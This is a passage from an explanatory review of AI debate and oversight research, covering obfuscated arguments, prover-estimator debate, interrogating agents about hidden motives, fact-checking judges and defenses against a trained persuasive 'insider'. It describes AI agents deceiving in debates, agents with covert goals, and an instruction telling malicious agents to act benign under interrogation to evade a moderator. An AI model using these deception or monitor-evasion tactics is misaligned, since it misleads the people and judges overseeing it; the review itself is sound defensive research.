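A judge could refuse to accept any long argument that depends on every step, but honest arguments can also be like this. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions, the unfinished argument trees already had around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on an individual claim. As far as they could tell, every physics question they studied could be given an obfuscated argument. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or would still hold with a few mistakes in it.

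Writing out every step, as the 2023 theorem requires, avoids the problem only when the steps are few enough for an AI to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even a computation that is short for an AI may be far too long for it to write in a form a person could check. The debaters must then explore only a few branches of the argument, so an attacker can hide a flaw in one they don't explore.

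### Letting the challenger be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the challenger does not have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. That claim becomes the subject of the next round, and at the end the judge compares the estimator's last probability with human judgment. The prover gains by correctly pointing out the estimator's errors.

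Suppose the prover makes ten claims and knows that exactly one is false, but not which one. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, which is the right amount of doubt even though it doesn't locate the flaw. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover earns little. If the prover repeats this with the chosen claim, the next error is at most about 1 point.

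The last step resembles interrogation. The system shows the prover only the final claim from the debate and asks for the evidence behind it, so the prover cannot shape its answer to fit the earlier rounds.

An honest prover can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small errors in its parts. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. The claim fails only if there are errors in at least a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones, so *ρ* is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong.

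If the prover has only a fragile argument, the protocol rejects it, even when the argument is correct. The estimator's work can also require a lot of computation. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims per round. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the mistake.

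Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she wrote that she did not think the protocol solved her original examples. Her question had been how to tell complicated honest arguments from obfuscated dishonest ones, and rejecting both kinds does not answer it. Irving conceded in the same discussion that the estimator must have access to what the prover knows, and that a prover that is a stronger or very different model could hide flaws from it. An attacker in a group of mixed models might have that advantage.

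*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. The challenger can either show that the argument is too fragile, which wins the debate, or pick one of its claims to examine further. Suppose a debater says that two-thirds of published papers support its view, when at most half do. It must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those it counted in its favor. A challenger that examines one of the counted papers at random therefore has at least a 25% chance of catching a lie, and after 16 independent tries the chance of having caught none is at most about 1%. If the debater instead claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could decide the matter, and the challenger would have to examine all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol bars arguments this fragile.

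The earlier guarantee held on average over many questions, while this one holds for each question. More runs are needed as the number of levels *d* in the argument grows, because the challenger catches a lie with probability only 1/*ρᵈ* in each run. With *ρ* equal to 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024. This is still far better than searching the whole argument, which would have about 9.5 billion claims at its lowest level if each claim split into 99. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only collect human judgments and has no information about how people reach them.

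A post-debate judge can use the same reasoning to decide how to ask questions. Checking a few pieces of evidence at random is worthwhile when an answer rests on many separate ones, but random questions will probably miss a single false step in an argument that needs every step to be correct.

### False stories that hold together

An attacker that prepares its story well may never contradict itself. In the price debate, suppose Agent 4 decides in advance that the cut is 20 percent of the original price. Every copy can then reply that the cut applies to $100, removes $20 and leaves a final price of $100. The replies agree with each other and the arithmetic is right. They conflict only with the question, in which the shop cut the new price.

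A copied attacker is still prepared if it keeps the same instructions and private notes. The judge therefore needs to check the answers against something other than each other. In the payments example, it could look up the payment, and in the price debate, it can go back to the wording of the question. In Barnes and Christiano's human debates, a "question-definer" served this purpose by explaining what the original question meant. This person saw the debaters' questions about the wording but not the debate, so the debate could not sway them.

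A falsehood is harder to expose when it belongs to a larger set of beliefs. One commenter on Barnes and Christiano's update argued that people build worldviews to be nearly self-consistent, so a believer can explain away each contradiction to one belief with another. A debater that questions a false study might hear that the study's critics are biased, and then that the critics' sources are biased too. Further questions will produce more replies that fit with these unless one reaches a fact that the judge can check independently.

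### Whom to ask after an attack has worked

A benign agent that the attacker has persuaded is not lying when it defends the wrong answer. After round 3 of the price debate, Agent 2 may believe that equal percentages cancel. If the judge then makes five copies of Agent 2, all five have read Agent 4's argument and may repeat it. If they do, a judge looking for contradictions would find none and might conclude that Agent 2 is reliable.

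Questioning copies of benign agents that never saw the debate should therefore work better, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. The protocols described above also hide the debate from the copies they question, but to stop a debater from tailoring its answers rather than to undo persuasion.

| Whom the judge asks | What it has read | What the reply can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
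| Benign agent after the debate | Everything | Which argument changed its mind | May sincerely repeat the attacker's claim |
| Copy of a benign agent from round 1 | The question and its own first answer | Its view before the attack | Lacks corrections made later |
| Copy of the attacker from when it made a claim | The debate up to that claim, and its instructions | What it meant by the claim | May have a prepared story |
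| New copy with no instructions or debate | Only the judge's question | What the model believes on its own | May share the model's usual mistakes |

A copy from round 1 is most useful if the judge asks about the step the attack depends on. If the judge asks Agent 2's copy which price the second percentage applies to, the copy could supply the missing argument, that the cut applies to $120, and the judge can check that against the original question. Asking for the final price would mostly repeat the first vote. The judge should ask neutrally, because quoting Agent 4's explanation would expose the copy to the same persuasion.

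Copies of the debaters that did not see the debate lack any good arguments made in it. Agent 3 chose A in round 1 because of an ordinary mistake, and its early copy would defend that mistake. If Agent 1 had corrected the mistake in round 2, the later version of Agent 3 would be more reliable. A judge can question both versions and ask the later one to justify its change of answer with a step that can be checked.

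Removing the debate from an attacker's context has a different effect. If the attack comes from hidden instructions and the judge also removes those, the resulting copy is another benign agent, which may help find the right answer but cannot explain the attacker's case. If somebody trained the model to deceive, as Ju and colleagues did with their insider, the deception is in its weights, and a copy with an empty context could still lie.

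## What has happened when a judge was allowed to ask questions?

Researchers have let judges question debaters between rounds, question single models outside any debate, and check facts with an outside source after a debate. None of these experiments had a judge question the debaters after the last round or included a persuasion attack on a group of agents. They are therefore indirect evidence about questioning debaters after a debate, though they show a good deal about how judges choose questions and misread answers.

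### People questioning people between rounds

In the main debates of Michael and colleagues, human judges questioned human debaters, who had read a science fiction story that the judge hadn't. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. After the opening statements, the judge took a turn before each new round and could write up to 750 characters to ask a question, explain a doubt or tell a debater what they still had to prove. The judge also decided when to end the debate.

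Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which they questioned a single adviser. They could ask questions in both settings, so the 10-point difference shows the value of an opponent but doesn't show whether questions helped. Two earlier experiments on the same kind of story found no significant benefit from one-turn and two-turn debates without questions from the judge. But those debates were also shorter, and their judges could skim the story, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of questions either.

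The consultancies come closer to testing questioning on its own, and the judges did badly in them. Dishonest advisers got the wrong answer accepted 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Careful questioning sometimes brought it out, but a judge who hasn't read the story has to guess what to ask for. The advisers quoted more of the story per round than two debaters did together (402 characters against 362), but the judges learned less from them.

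The judges' scores were no better, averaging −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies with a human adviser. A judge who reported 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, so the average judge in a consultancy would have done better by asking nothing. Most of that shortfall comes from the penalty for extra rounds.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as an adviser, and questioning worked differently on it. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The researchers suggest that judges can spot a clumsy lie, but that an honest adviser can never fully convince them it isn't lying. GPT-4 was a 2023 model that had not been trained to deceive, so we probably can't infer much about a skilled attacker from this result.

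In a third of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning that decided the case. The researchers propose requiring another round whenever a judge changes their mind. A post-debate judge could similarly tell the losing side why it is about to lose and read one reply.

### The same debates with and without questions

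Khan and colleagues made the comparison that the earlier experiment lacked. Some human judges read a finished three-round debate between two AIs, while others could comment or ask questions after the first and second rounds. Both groups were equally accurate. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate toward whatever seems most uncertain.

Judges had little room to improve. They were already right 88% of the time in debates, while people who could read the whole story had scored 89% on the broader set of hard questions from which the debate questions came. Judges most often erred because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations, and a judge can't ask for a better passage without knowing that it exists.

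In debates on 400 questions, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters between rounds, then gave the transcripts to several AI judges. None of the judges benefited from the questioning, and accuracy fell overall. However, every judge except GPT-4-Turbo was reading replies to another model's questions.

Longer questioning did seem to help when the judge had a single adviser. When Khan and colleagues extended these consultancies to as many as six rounds, AI judges became more accurate, because advisers arguing for wrong answers became less persuasive. Extending debates in the same way did not improve accuracy. Questions may partly make up for a missing opponent, and add little when an opponent is already there to object. If an attacker has won a collaborative debate, there may be no opponent left, so the consultancy result could be more relevant than the debate result.

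Kenton and colleagues, however, found no significant change in accuracy when they cut their consultancies from three rounds to one. When their AI judges questioned advisers arguing for the answer the advisers themselves would have chosen, the judges were about equally likely to be convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. An adviser that sincerely believes a wrong answer is much like a benign agent that an attacker has persuaded, and questioning did not expose the error.

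### A tie that discouraged further tests

Kenton and colleagues left interactive debate out of their much larger study because Khan and colleagues had found no improvement from it. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which studied debates on questions without an agreed answer, also used only plain debate. It cited earlier studies as evidence that plain debate gives better results than interactive debate, although the two had tied with human judges. Elasky and colleagues did not let judges ask questions either. Rahman and colleagues did, but they compared debate with a single adviser.

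The evidence against letting judges question debaters therefore comes largely from one reading task and from AI models from 2023. The judges in that task could not read the story and had to rely on the debaters for every fact. A judge that already knows the facts, or can calculate them, could ask much sharper questions. Since then, researchers have mostly studied questioning outside debate, with one model questioning another.

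### Examining a single claim

A model can examine another model's claim with no debate at all. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had an examiner question the model that made the claim, then decide whether the claim was correct:

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes a first set of questions.
2. The other model answers them one at a time.
3. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
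4. The examiner rules the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear ruling, the claim counts as rejected.

In one examination, a model had claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus and described Hera as the goddess of marriage, and the examiner rejected the claim. Examiners asked six or seven questions on average. Between 9% and 15% of examinations ended without a clear ruling.

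The test used 1,000 factual questions from each of four collections. When ChatGPT played both roles and a majority of three examinations decided the verdict, the method caught 76 to 84% of the false claims. Of the claims it rejected, 82 to 87% were false.

The table shows results for GPT-3 examining its own claims. The scores are F1 scores for detecting false claims, which balance the share of false claims that were caught against the share of rejected claims that were false.

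| Test | Only "Are you sure?" | Questions without follow-ups | One full examination | Majority of three examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 28.9 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA | 31.8 | 71.1 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| Natural Questions | 32.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| PopQA | 34.8 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

Asking specific questions worked far better than asking the model whether it was sure, which caught only 18 to 23% of its false claims. The value of follow-up questions is less clear. Cohen and colleagues report a large loss without them, but they compare a single examination without follow-ups to a vote across several examinations with them. Compared with a single full examination, dropping the follow-ups lowered scores by only 0.2 to 3.9 points. Repeating the examination improved the results more than adding follow-ups did.

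The researchers also asked the models to write false answers. ChatGPT rejected 87 to 99% of them, again by a majority of three examinations. However, the models were not trying to win with these answers.

### When the false answers agree

The method looks for contradictions, so it can miss a false claim when the model supports it with false answers that are consistent with it. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations closely. The examined model had given at least one false answer under questioning in about 80% of the cases where the examiner wrongly accepted a false claim, compared with about half of the cases where the examiner caught it.

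In one case, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners. When the examiner asked how many it has, the model again said eight and added that three edges meet at each one. An octahedron has six vertices, and four edges meet at each. The model's answers were consistent with each other because they described a real shape, the cube. Repeating the question would only have produced the same description, as it would with an attacker that had prepared its story.

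### Building questions from an explanation

A judge also has to come up with good questions. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes follow-up questions from a model's own explanation, again outside any debate. The system reduces the original question and the explanation to short statements with a subject, a verb and an object. Then it looks for statements that share a subject or can be chained together, and turns them into a yes-or-no question with an expected answer.

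For example, one person at a charity dinner donates items for an auction and another hands out flyers. When asked who is giving, the model explains that the first person is giving items, but then names the second. The system's follow-up question is whether donating items implies giving them. To be consistent with its explanation, the model must answer yes, which undercuts its choice of the second person.

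Human raters gave a question the top score only if it could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. The best version of the system produced top-scoring questions in 45.0% of its attempts, compared with 38.3% for the best version that simply told a language model to write questions. The second method's failures were usually less obvious, since in 45.0% of its attempts it wrote a proper yes-or-no question that couldn't reveal a contradiction.

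The percentages don't reflect how many questions each method wrote. For each of the same 20 explanations, the system wrote two questions and the plain language model wrote three, which produced 18 top-scoring questions from the system and 23 from the plain model. The system's advantage is that it wasted fewer questions. It produced nothing usable in 30.0% of its attempts, but software can detect that kind of failure more easily than a pointless question.

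Asking the system for three questions per explanation instead of two produced no more good ones on average. Across the versions that Villa and colleagues tested, the share of attempts with a top score was 37.5% when the system wrote one question per explanation, 32.5% when it wrote two and 21.7% when it wrote three. Multiplying each share by the number of questions gives an average of 0.38, 0.65 and 0.65 good questions per explanation. The researchers rated the questions but did not measure how often an examiner reached the right verdict.

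### Asking an agent about its motives

Cohen's examiners and Villa's system check whether a claim or an explanation is coherent. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents about themselves to find out whether they had a hidden purpose. The study used an imitation of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. Some agents were told to take part sincerely, and others to covertly promote a product, push a political view, extract sensitive information or post spam.

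The researchers' system, Bot-Mod, reads one post or comment and then asks its author up to three questions, each of a different type:

- A process question asks about something the agent probably didn't prepare for, such as how it chose where to post and what it did next.
- A request for specifics asks for details that somebody could check, such as the links the agent has shared and the threads it posted them in.
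- A confident claim states that the agent seems to be serving some outside goal and invites it to correct this. Interviewers call this the Scharff technique.

Bot-Mod has four wordings of each type and picks one at random, so an agent can't prepare for the exact question.

The unusual part is how it reads the replies. It does not ask a judge whether a reply sounds innocent. For each possible intent *t*, it tells a language model to play an agent with that intent and measures how probable the model finds the real agent's reply, word by word. The probability of each intent then changes as follows:

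*P*ₖ(*t*) ∝ *P*ₖ₋₁(*t*) × exp(*β*[*s*ₖ(*t*) − *μ*(*t*)]).

Here *P*ₖ₋₁(*t*) is the probability of the intent before the reply, and *s*ₖ(*t*) is the average log-probability per token of the reply under that intent. *μ*(*t*) is the same average for typical replies from other agents, which corrects for intents that make almost any reply look likely. The researchers fitted the constant *β* to training data and got 15.4.

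Suppose only two intents are possible and, based on the post, sincere participation is 70% likely and hidden promotion is 30% likely. The reply scores 0.05 below typical under sincere participation and 0.05 above typical under promotion. The difference of 0.10 multiplies the odds of promotion by exp(15.4 × 0.10), or about 4.7. The odds rise from 0.43 to 2.0, so promotion is now 67% likely. Bot-Mod flags an agent when the probabilities of the malicious intents add up to at least 50%.

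### What the questions added

The main score in these experiments combines two F1 scores, one for telling malicious agents from benign ones and one for naming the type of malice. The researchers set Bot-Mod's constants using seven Moltbook communities, then tested it on new agents from those communities and on agents from six others. A version that asked no questions judged each agent by its post alone.

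| Method | Score, same communities | False accusations | Score, new communities | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.610 | 6.6% | 0.604 | 12.2% |
| Random questions | 0.637 | 8.7% | 0.601 | 8.6% |
| Bot-Mod's questions, read by an AI judge | 0.655 | 14.0% | 0.661 | 15.4% |
| Bot-Mod's questions and scoring | 0.736 | 9.1% | 0.684 | 7.0% |

Random questions barely helped, so the choice of question mattered. Questions written by an earlier interrogation system, AgentXposed, did little better than random ones when Bot-Mod scored the replies. The benefit was largest for comments, which were less than half as long as posts and so gave Bot-Mod less information before it asked anything.

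Leaving out the process question lowered the score by 0.044 in the same communities and 0.031 in new ones. Leaving out the confident claim lowered it by 0.053 and 0.035. Leaving out the request for specifics made almost no difference, but Bot-Mod never looked up the links and threads it asked for. It only measured how typical the reply was, so the experiment didn't test the main reason for asking for checkable details. Three different types of question also worked better than three confident claims (0.736 against 0.691 in the same communities).

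Al-Lawati and colleagues gave the same questions and replies to several ordinary judges, methods that had previously judged agents by their posts. Most became more accurate overall, but all of them falsely accused two to four times as many benign agents as before. For the simplest method, which asked a model for the most likely intent, the rate of false accusations in the same communities rose from 5.5% to 15.8%. This is a risk for any judge that has to accuse somebody before it can overturn a vote.

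### Believing a denial

A one-line attack showed the risk of relying on interrogation most clearly. After the malicious agents had posted, the researchers added an instruction that told them to act benign if a moderator interrogated them. The posts stayed the same, so the attack could affect only their answers to the moderator. The table shows the share of malicious agents each method caught.

| Method | Communities | Caught without the instruction | Caught with it |
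|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge reading the replies | Same | 63.9% | 52.6% |
| AI judge reading the replies | New | 69.9% | 57.0% |
| Bot-Mod | Same | 67.2% | 70.6% |
| Bot-Mod | New | 58.2% | 62.6% |

The AI judge caught 11 to 13 percentage points fewer malicious agents because it took their claims of innocence at face value. Bot-Mod caught slightly more because its scoring detected that agents who suddenly insist they are harmless don't talk the way sincere participants usually do. However, it became a little worse at identifying the type of malice.

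This was a weak attack. The agent did not know how the system scored its replies, and an attacker that did could practice answering like an ordinary participant. The agents were also small models following written instructions, and the researchers did not test agents with hidden goals trained into them, like Ju and colleagues' insider.

The results also depended on which model served as moderator. Those above used Qwen3-8B to score replies. With Llama-3.1-8B instead, Bot-Mod falsely accused 24 to 27% of benign agents, and with Mistral-7B it falsely accused 35 to 40%, even though the constants had been refitted for each model. Bot-Mod still scored higher overall than the other methods, but a defense that accuses a third of innocent participants would be hard to use.

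Bot-Mod would face two further problems in a debate. It can choose only from a fixed list of intents. The closest to a persuasion attack is pushing a view while seeming even-handed, which was among the intents it most often mistook for sincere participation. It also looks for bad intent rather than wrong answers, and a benign agent that the attacker had persuaded would have no bad intent to detect.

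### A few fact checks can make a judge worse

The judge can instead question a source that has no side in the debate. A small experiment in 2026 tested this by letting the judge ask questions after the last round. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with one correct and one plausible but wrong answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the description, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. There were three debates per question, 318 in total.

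The judge could not read the description. After reading the transcript, it could ask a fact checker, another copy of the 70B model, whether the description supported a particular claim. The fact checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
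| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Allowing a few checks made both judges worse. With two checks, the larger judge accepted about 30 wrong answers instead of 6. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main causes.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when the fact checker rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text said that the government had paid and didn't mention any dispute. The fact checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

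In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, it asked about a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, got a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest side had the better case. A quotation checker can mislead a judge in the same way, by confirming a quotation that is accurate but irrelevant.

Both judges gave a single check too much weight. The larger judge was right 98.1% of the time without checks, which is odds of about 52 to 1. Suppose the fact checker wrongly answers "no" to 5% of an honest debater's claims and always answers "no" to a dishonest debater's. A "no" about the favored debater is then 20 times as likely if that debater is dishonest, so it should reduce the 52-to-1 odds to 2.6 to 1. The judge should become much less confident but keep its verdict. This calculation treats all the debates as equally clear, though they were not, but it shows how strong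 a single check has to be before it should overturn a careful reading.

The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, all with the larger judge. If that judge still got 1.9% of debates wrong, as it did with no checks, it would have about a 47% chance of getting all 39 right. The result is consistent with many checks being better than a few, but it can't show that they are better than none.

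The experiment does not show that fact-checking is generally harmful. The judge started out nearly perfect, so it had little room to improve, and a better fact checker would remove many of the larger judge's mistakes. After a successful persuasion attack, a judge might start out much less accurate, and the same checks could then help. The experiment did not test a judge that could also question the debaters.

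### What makes a question useful

A question is useful if a true claim and a false one would lead to different replies. "Are you sure?" fails because a model will say yes whether it believes its mistake or is lying. Cohen and colleagues found that in 87.5% of the examinations in which ChatGPT correctly caught a false claim, it asked a better question, about something that had to be true if the claim was true.

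The octahedron example shows how this can work even when the model's story is consistent. The model had said the shape has eight vertices with three edges at each. Every edge joins two vertices, so this implies 8 × 3 / 2 = 12 edges. The judge could then ask how many faces the shape has. If the model says six, it is no longer describing an octahedron, which has eight by definition. If it says eight, its numbers break Euler's formula. In a solid like this one, vertices minus edges plus faces must equal 2, but 8 − 12 + 8 is 4. With either reply, the judge can find a mistake without knowing the number of vertices in advance.

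The reply also has to bear on the point in dispute. In the price debate, a judge could ask Agent 4 whether the shop raised the price by 20 percent and get a true, easily verified reply that doesn't help, because both sides agree on it. The smaller judge in the fact-checking experiment repeatedly made this kind of mistake. Before asking a question, a judge can write down which reply would count against which answer. If no reply would count against any answer, it should ask something else.

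Each question should contain only one claim. "Did the government pay the penalty without dispute?" contains two, that the government paid and that it didn't dispute the penalty, so a "no" could deny either. Asking about them separately would have protected the honest debater. Questions for debaters should also be split, because an evasive debater can answer only the easier half.

Finally, somebody has to check the reply against something the debater doesn't control. A request for links is worth little if nobody opens them.

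## How much of a persuasion attack do these defenses undo?

A search of recent preprints found no experiment in which one judge questioned the debaters and another reviewed the transcript after the same attacked debate. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) found that a judge made the final decision in 38.4% of the systems it covered. But Ju and colleagues settled their debates by vote, so the closest evidence comes from tests of other defenses against an attacker, and from a judge that reviewed debates with no attacker.

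### The recovery fraction

The recovery fraction is the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that a defense restores:

*R* = (accuracy with the defense − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack).

Clean accuracy is the group's accuracy with no attack and no defense. If an attack lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% and a defense brings it back to 65%, *R* is 15/30, or 0.5. *R* is 0 if the defense doesn't change accuracy and negative if it lowers accuracy further.

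The fraction *R* is unreliable when the attack does little harm. Nilayam and colleagues' adversary lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents on hard mathematics by 0.3 points. A defense that gained half a point there by chance would have an *R* of 1.7.

A judge could also get a high *R* without recognizing the attack. A strong judge could ignore the transcript, solve the problem itself and score above the group's clean accuracy. Researchers would have to compare the judge with the same model answering without the transcript to find out what the transcript contributes.

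### One insider against three agents

Ju and colleagues report the fullest set of measurements, from 1,200 debates per condition on MMLU-Pro questions. Their trained insider lowered the benign agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%, a loss of 43.5 points. It also lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points on four question sets it had never seen, which covered misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic and medicine.

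Most of this damage came from skill at persuasion. When the researchers gave the insider's base model the same hidden goal but no training, accuracy fell only to 61.0%.

The benign agents were easy targets in some respects. Their instructions limited each argument to three sentences, which left little room to work through a problem. The researchers also told one of the three agents to be extremely suggestible and to prefer other agents' answers to its own. But that agent can't explain the whole loss, because even if it had been wrong every time, the other two would have averaged only 38.1%.

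### Naming the insider afterward

Ju and colleagues looked for the insider with a monitor that ran on the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as the benign agents and had to reply immediately with a single digit.

It correctly named the insider in 13.0% of attacked debates. In clean debates, it accused an agent 20.5% of the time. Accusing agents at random at that rate would have named the insider in about 5% of attacked debates, so it did pick up some sign of the attack. Its accusations would still be a poor basis for action. At most 39% of them would be correct if half of all debates contained an insider, and at most 7% if one in ten did.

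Naming the insider restores accuracy only if the group then debates again without it. The published figures put a ceiling on what that would achieve:

- The benign agents' majority vote failed to produce the right answer in 74.4% of attacked debates.
- In 68.5% of attacked debates, the majority chose the insider's answer and the monitor missed the insider.
- That leaves at most 5.9% of debates in which the monitor caught the insider and there was a failed vote to correct.

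Correcting every one of those would win back 5.9 of the 43.5 points that the majority vote lost, for a recovery fraction of 0.14.

The same monitor did far better against the persuader that Bozdag and colleagues trained, identifying it in 58.7% of debates. A monitor that could reason before replying might also catch more insiders.

A judge looking for the right answer may have an easier task than Liu and colleagues' judges did. Liu and colleagues told their debaters not to invent facts, so their judges had to resist slanted accounts of real evidence. The insider had no such limit and often presented a derivation that seemed to lead to its answer. For example, it added 1, 2, 3 and 4 and got 12, an error a judge can catch by checking the sum.

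### Three filters and a retrained group

Ju and colleagues tested three filters that hide some messages from the benign agents during the debate. All three adapt methods for keeping a network working when some of its members send false information.

- W-MSR counts answers. Each agent ignores the one dissenting message whose answer has the least support.
- SAC reads the messages. A model scores each one, and an agent ignores at most one message that scores below its own.
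- CP-WBFT measures confidence, using the probability that each speaker's model gave to the answer it declared. An agent ignores every speaker less confident than itself.

They also tried adversarial training, which changes the benign agents instead of their messages. They collected moments when the insider had addressed an agent and sampled several replies from the agent's model. They then trained the model to prefer replies that matched the agent's answer at the same point in an attack-free debate on the same question. The training never supplied the correct answer. It also did not reward stubbornness as such, because an agent might have changed its mind for good reasons in the attack-free debate.

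| Defense | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% | 0 |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% | 0.48 |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% | 0.26 |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% | 1.00 |

The most effective filter counted the support for each answer and ignored the arguments. While no other debater agrees with the insider, this count can identify the insider however well it argues. The filter may lose this advantage once the insider converts another debater, because the insider's answer may no longer have the least support.

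SAC is the closest of the three to a transcript-reading judge, since a model evaluates what each agent wrote. It recovered about half as much as W-MSR, possibly because a message that persuades an agent also persuades the model that scores it. SAC is also cautious about discarding messages, because an agent can't ignore one that scores at least as well as its own. CP-WBFT recovered the least, though it should have had an advantage. The researchers assigned the insider its answer, and the insider's model typically gave that answer a low probability.

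Adversarial training restored almost all the accuracy lost to the attack. The retrained agents were slightly more accurate than the original ones even without an attack, so part of their score under attack reflects that improvement. Measured against their own clean accuracy of 71.3%, the recovery fraction is 0.95. The training used attacks from an earlier version of the insider, but it also protected the agents against Bozdag and colleagues' persuader. Accuracy under that attack rose from 42.8% to 68.1%, a recovery fraction of 0.97.

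Only someone who can retrain the agents can use this defense. A post-debate judge needs only the transcript or a way to question the agents, so it could protect a group of agents with different owners.

All of these fractions may overstate how much the defenses would undo against a determined attacker, because Ju and colleagues trained their insider on an undefended group and never retrained it against any of the defenses. They left adaptive attacks and resolution by a judge to future work.

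### The same filters in another game

The filters did worse in a second experiment by Ju and colleagues, in which three benign agents start at different positions on a line and try to gather at one point. No point is the right answer, so the experiment measures how often the agents gather within ten rounds. The insider lowered this rate from 45.8% to 14.0%. W-MSR raised it to 23.3%, a recovery fraction of 0.29. The other two filters recovered nothing, leaving the rate just below 14%.

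SAC also lowered the success rate when there was no attack, from 45.8% to 25.1%. In the question-answering debates, the drop was only about half a point. A defense that looks harmless on one task therefore needs testing on any other task before someone uses it there.

The insider's effect also depended on where it sat in the communication network. In a version with five benign agents, the group was arranged in a star, so the outer agents could communicate only through the one at the center. An insider at the center reduced the success rate from 24.1% to 1.8%. When the insider was on the outside and a stubborn benign agent held the center, the attack failed, and the group gathered slightly more often than it did without an insider. Restricting which agents can communicate with each other may therefore limit an attack, though groups arranged in a ring or a line coordinated badly even without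 an insider.

### Going back to the first answers

The filters protect agents before they reply. A judge reviews the debate after the insider has already swayed agents, but in the debates run by Ju and colleagues, it could still have counted the agents' first answers, which the insider had not influenced.

If a vote on the benign agents' first answers were right 60% of the time (an invented figure), its recovery fraction would be 0.79, well above that of any of the filters. Any judge that reads the full transcript should have to do better than this simple vote.

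The rule has two weaknesses. The first is that an agent's first answer can be noisy. When the researchers resampled a benign agent's first reply, it contained the same answer only 58.4% of the time, compared with 90.0% for its final submission. The second is that in practice nobody knows which agent is the insider, so the insider's vote would count too.

### A judge that overturned votes

One study has measured what happens when a judge reads the transcript of a collaborative debate and may overrule the vote. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions from six tests. There was no attacker, so the results show what harm a judge might do in ordinary use, not how much of an attack it would undo.

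The agents answered independently, debated for two rounds and voted. The vote was right 74.3% of the time. 
In total, 686 debates ended in a two-to-one split, and the dissenter was right in 175 of them. Perfect judgment on the split debates would therefore have raised accuracy by 10 points.

GPT-4o read the complete record of each split debate and made a ruling. It overturned the majority 164 times, correctly in 70 cases and wrongly in 94. The net loss was 24 answers, or 1.37 percentage points.

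That loss is uncertain. If correct and incorrect reversals were equally likely, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time by chance. Some of the 94 incorrect reversals may also have done no harm. He and colleagues count the majority as right in every split where the dissenter was wrong, but when a question has more than two possible answers, the majority and the dissenter can both be wrong. Their figures for GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, suggest this happened. If the majority had been right in all 60 splits where the dissenter was wrong, the agents would have been right in only 37 of the 61 debates that ended unanimously, which would make unanimous groups less reliable than divided ones.

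He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to blind spots it shares with the debaters. The rarity of correct dissenters also contributed. The judge sided with 40% of the dissenters who were right and 18% of those who were wrong, so it had some ability to tell them apart. But wrong dissenters were almost three times as common, so siding with dissenters lowered the judge's accuracy overall.

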